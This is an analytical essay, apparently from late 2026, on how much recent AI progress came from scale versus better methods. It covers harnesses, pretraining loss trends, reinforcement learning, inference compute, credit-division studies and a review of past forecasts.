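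GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The two runs used the same model, so its size and training can't explain the 30-point gap.

The difference was the *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the code around a model that controls how it is called. A harness writes the prompts, runs any tools the model calls, and keeps track of what has happened so far. In a long puzzle, for instance, a model may lose what its first moves revealed unless the harness saves that information and supplies it again.

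Better harnesses can't account for most of the year's gain on this test, because models went from under 1 per cent to 70 per cent without an adapted harness. But harnesses can affect whether a model is usable. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said that the model used fewer actions than a human baseline on 96 per cent of the test's levels. OpenAI changed the harness for operating a computer at the same time. The new model and harness together completed a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, but the company gives no separate figure for either.

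Developers may also train models for the tests. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that researchers want good results at launch, so they take inspiration from published tests when they choose problems for reinforcement learning. He thought this could help explain why models scored so well while their economic effect lagged. Training for the tests can't explain a correct proof of an open conjecture, since nobody had the answer to train on.

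### Three flat years, then a steep fall

OpenAI measures pretraining loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The figures below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with perplexity calculated from the loss.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
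| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. During those years models became able to solve long problems and work as agents. If the chart is right, at least one change of function happened while the loss, the old measure of progress, stayed nearly the same.

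In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' method, that puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its trend, well short of the ten years the group requires for a discontinuity.

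The pseudonymous gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company had far more computing power than it had been able to use, so it could apply its accumulated research and enlarge its models several times in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

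On this account, loss fell because of both new methods and greater scale, and neither would have been enough alone at the time. The account also implies that loss won't keep falling as steeply, because a company can catch up only once.

Ord worries that the break might also be partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact but mentions another problem: OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), has since published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and its loss also falls over time. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

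Broad measures of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in a December note that models differ in how well they use extra output. If the newer models predict text much better but gain less from writing more, their loss would improve faster than their test scores. METR offers this as a hypothesis and says it has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

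The most visible change in Anthropic's models came with Mythos. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of the models' capability in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if progress is also 1.63 times as fast afterwards. A larger model could explain the jump, and dprkay suspects that progress sped up because Anthropic used Mythos in its own research. METR could publish almost none of the underlying data, so outsiders can't test this.

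### What reinforcement learning added

The clearest measurement of reinforcement learning's effect is still the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but o3's capability score was 22 points higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes an estimate by Ho and Berg that the step from conventional to reasoning models was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models cost much more to run, however.

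Reinforcement learning is an expensive way to learn. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, Sutskever explained, it may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a single grade. If the grade is only pass or fail and the model passes with probability *p*, the information in the grade is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

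bits. That is one bit when the model passes half the time, 0.08 bits when it passes once in a hundred attempts and 0.00002 bits when it passes once in a million. A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns almost nothing from trying.

This is one reason pretraining still matters. If better pretraining raises the pass rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, each attempt carries nearly 4,000 times as much information, and a problem that was useless for training becomes useful. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it to a task.

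Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly because they started from so little. If it takes up 1 per cent of a training budget, increasing it a hundredfold only doubles the total, but a second hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about fifty. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues on these grounds that the recent acceleration in METR's measure may be a one-time gain, worth less than a year of ordinary progress, as reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining in scale. It may already have caught up by November 2025, when Sutskever had the impression from Twitter posts that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

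The METR trend doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale, because several things changed at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Over the same few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, so we can't tell from the timing which of these was responsible.

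One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for these conditions with reinforcement learning. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning are narrower than those from pretraining, which improved GPT-3 at nearly everything at once.

### What longer thinking added

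A model can use inference compute to reason at greater length or to try a problem many times. Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
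| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

In this calculation, making a hundred times as many attempts helps as much as using a model that is a hundred times as likely to succeed on each one. So a developer can reach the same result by improving the model or by running the old one for longer. But this works only if there is a reliable way to check the attempts. Mathematics often has one, unlike legal strategy or fiction. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's October papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

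Progress that depended only on spending more and more per answer would soon become unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects such spending as the explanation for METR's results. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If it does, each extra hour of work is becoming more expensive.

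Extra reasoning helps models much less with visual perception than with text, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google. A model that has misread a picture can reason for a long time from the wrong starting point. The exam contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

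The average for the same five models fell to 86 per cent when Kelly and colleagues required the right answer every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates can produce such a fall, as they do with ten-digit sums. A model that has a 97 per cent chance of answering each of five independent versions correctly will get all five right only 86 per cent of the time.

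Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, and found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). A better pretrained model can therefore work out internally what an older one could work out only by using more inference compute. In later models, pretraining may provide some of the gains that were credited to reasoning in 2024.

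### Dividing the credit

The most direct attempt to measure the contribution of scale is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted the formula

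ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* log₁₀ *C* + period + developer + remainder

where *y* is the score and *C* the training compute. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, the developer term captures a company's private methods, and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to one model.

Mertens and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.79, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2. A model that answers 50 per cent of questions correctly would reach 69 per cent with ten times the compute and 83 per cent with a hundred times. Shared improvements in method between the first and last periods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Over the same time, the compute used for the best-scoring model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, an increase more than four times as large on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that scale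 explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

Their estimate that GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B looks too high, though. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷. That is more than ten times what OpenAI's naming rule suggests and what *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates for the largest runs a year later. An overestimate would also explain why GPT-4.5 looks unusually inefficient in the study. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, scale would still be the largest single factor.

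The study also provides little evidence about reasoning models, because its data end in March 2025 and its compute estimates, based on parameters and training tokens, leave out most reinforcement learning. On a test of difficult mathematics, methods mattered somewhat more, and the shared improvement had the same effect as using 11 times as much compute.

Scale mattered most at the frontier, but methods mattered more for reaching an existing level of performance with less compute. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences in scores. Even among models from the same developer, those near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom.

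Patel and Han reached a different ranking by comparing data with model design. They found that better data saved about three times as much compute as better designs, but this result comes from training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, perhaps a thirty-millionth of a frontier run in 2026. They suspect that careful data selection matters less in large models, which have room to store a lot of poor text as well. They also think efficiency is the wrong way to value model design, because many improvements made it possible to use more compute by keeping very long training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. They compare this to replacing a sailing boat with a container ship, which may be no faster but can carry far more.

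### Does the value of a method depend on scale?

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this estimate by removing recent improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The individual savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none. Adding estimates for untested improvements still left the total below a factor of 100.

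They found most of the missing efficiency in the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order, to transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The trend gives a factor of about 350 when extended to the compute typical of 2023. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla results on balancing model size and amount of text together account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude.

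The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. A small error in the slope would change the factor of 350 considerably. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by examining individual algorithms. It found that some help at any scale, but the most important ones tended to need a lot of compute. These all changed attention, a part of the transformer, though the paper warns that this may only reflect which algorithms it selected.

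This makes it harder to find good new methods through small experiments. A technique that looks mediocre in a small model might be excellent in a large one, and researchers don't always have enough compute to check. Limits on compute would then slow progress in methods too.

Davidson thinks the effect matters less for measuring current progress. A company that compares this month's method with one from a few months ago tests both at nearly the same scale, so little of the measured gain comes from growth in compute. The problem is serious mainly for comparisons that span many years and many orders of magnitude of compute.

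### Why there may be no single answer

Suppose a small model using an old method scores 10 on a test. Enlarging the model raises the score to 20. Using a new method in the small model instead raises the score from 10 to 12. Doing both raises it to 60. How much of the 50-point gain came from scale?

| Order of the changes | Gain credited to scale | Gain credited to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Scale first, then method | 10 | 40 |
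| Method first, then scale | 48 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 29 | 21 |

All three answers are arithmetically correct. Most of the gain appeared only when both changes were made, and any way of dividing that part between them is a convention. The average in the last row is called a Shapley value, and Mertens and colleagues use it to divide the differences among their 809 models. It is a fair convention, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one of the causes. Without the new method, for example, the gain would have been 10 points, not 29.

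Their formula also rules out this kind of interaction because, like Aschenbrenner's estimate, it assumes that a method saves the same share of compute at every scale.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the model chosen as the starting point. In a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers, every model has the same mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the network. The algorithm never changes, but compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. Compared with ordinary transformers, the models are always about twice as efficient, so the growth is zero.

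Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to divide the credit between scale and better methods. A model needs good pretraining before it can get enough rewards to learn from, and without those rewards, much of what it learned in pretraining might go unused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that better algorithms can make new kinds of ability possible as well as reduce the compute needed. If the old method would never have produced an ability, the new method's value can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

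The narrower question of whether the old method would have been enough at the new scale does have an answer. To find it for the mathematics of 2026, someone would have to train a model of GPT-6 Astra's size with GPT-3's methods and see what it could prove. This would be very expensive, and no company has reported doing it.

### How the forecasts have fared

In 2021 nostalgebraist correctly predicted that larger language models would be very useful, but also predicted that they would reason no better than GPT-3 in any way that mattered. The second prediction now looks wrong for language models in general, because their reasoning has settled major open problems. It might still be right about the effect of size alone, since reinforcement learning also contributed. But the finding by Wang and colleagues makes that less likely, because it links better pretraining to better reasoning even when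 the model writes nothing down. Nostalgebraist also observed that larger models fail less often but just as badly, and this has held up better. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* still sometimes missed questions that are easy for people.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027. He expected models to turn from chatbots into agents, and they did. He also expected computing to grow 100- to 1,000-fold after GPT-4. If the largest runs of 2026 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the increase so far is 10- to 30-fold, and another year of fivefold growth would bring it to between 50- and 150-fold, around the bottom of his range. Progress in mathematics has nevertheless been at least as dramatic as he predicted. This fits his view that better methods would supply much of the next jump, but it gives less support to forecasting progress from computing alone. His forecast that a model could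 do an AI researcher's whole job remains open.

Sutskever's forecast is the hardest to judge. In November 2025 he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and nobody has yet tried that with the methods of that time. He was right that research would matter again, if gw's account of OpenAI's two years of accumulated work is correct. His suggestion that those methods would make some progress and then stall looks weaker so far, because the loss fell faster and the mathematical results arrived within about a year. He also thought that models learn far less efficiently than people. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar puzzles is evidence against this, but learning the rules of a puzzle is a much smaller task than learning a profession.

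Branwen had come closest on mathematics. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, named mathematics as a possible surprise and said that automatic theorem proving might be near a phase transition. The reasons included growing compute, but also models that write out their reasoning and programs that search through possible proofs. The essay also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, which a later note calls the essay's most important wrong prediction.

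Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That inference assumes that research in other fields is enough like mathematics. Proofs are unusually easy to check, which helps with both reinforcement learning and repeated attempts, while an experiment in AI research can take weeks and a lot of compute to produce a result.
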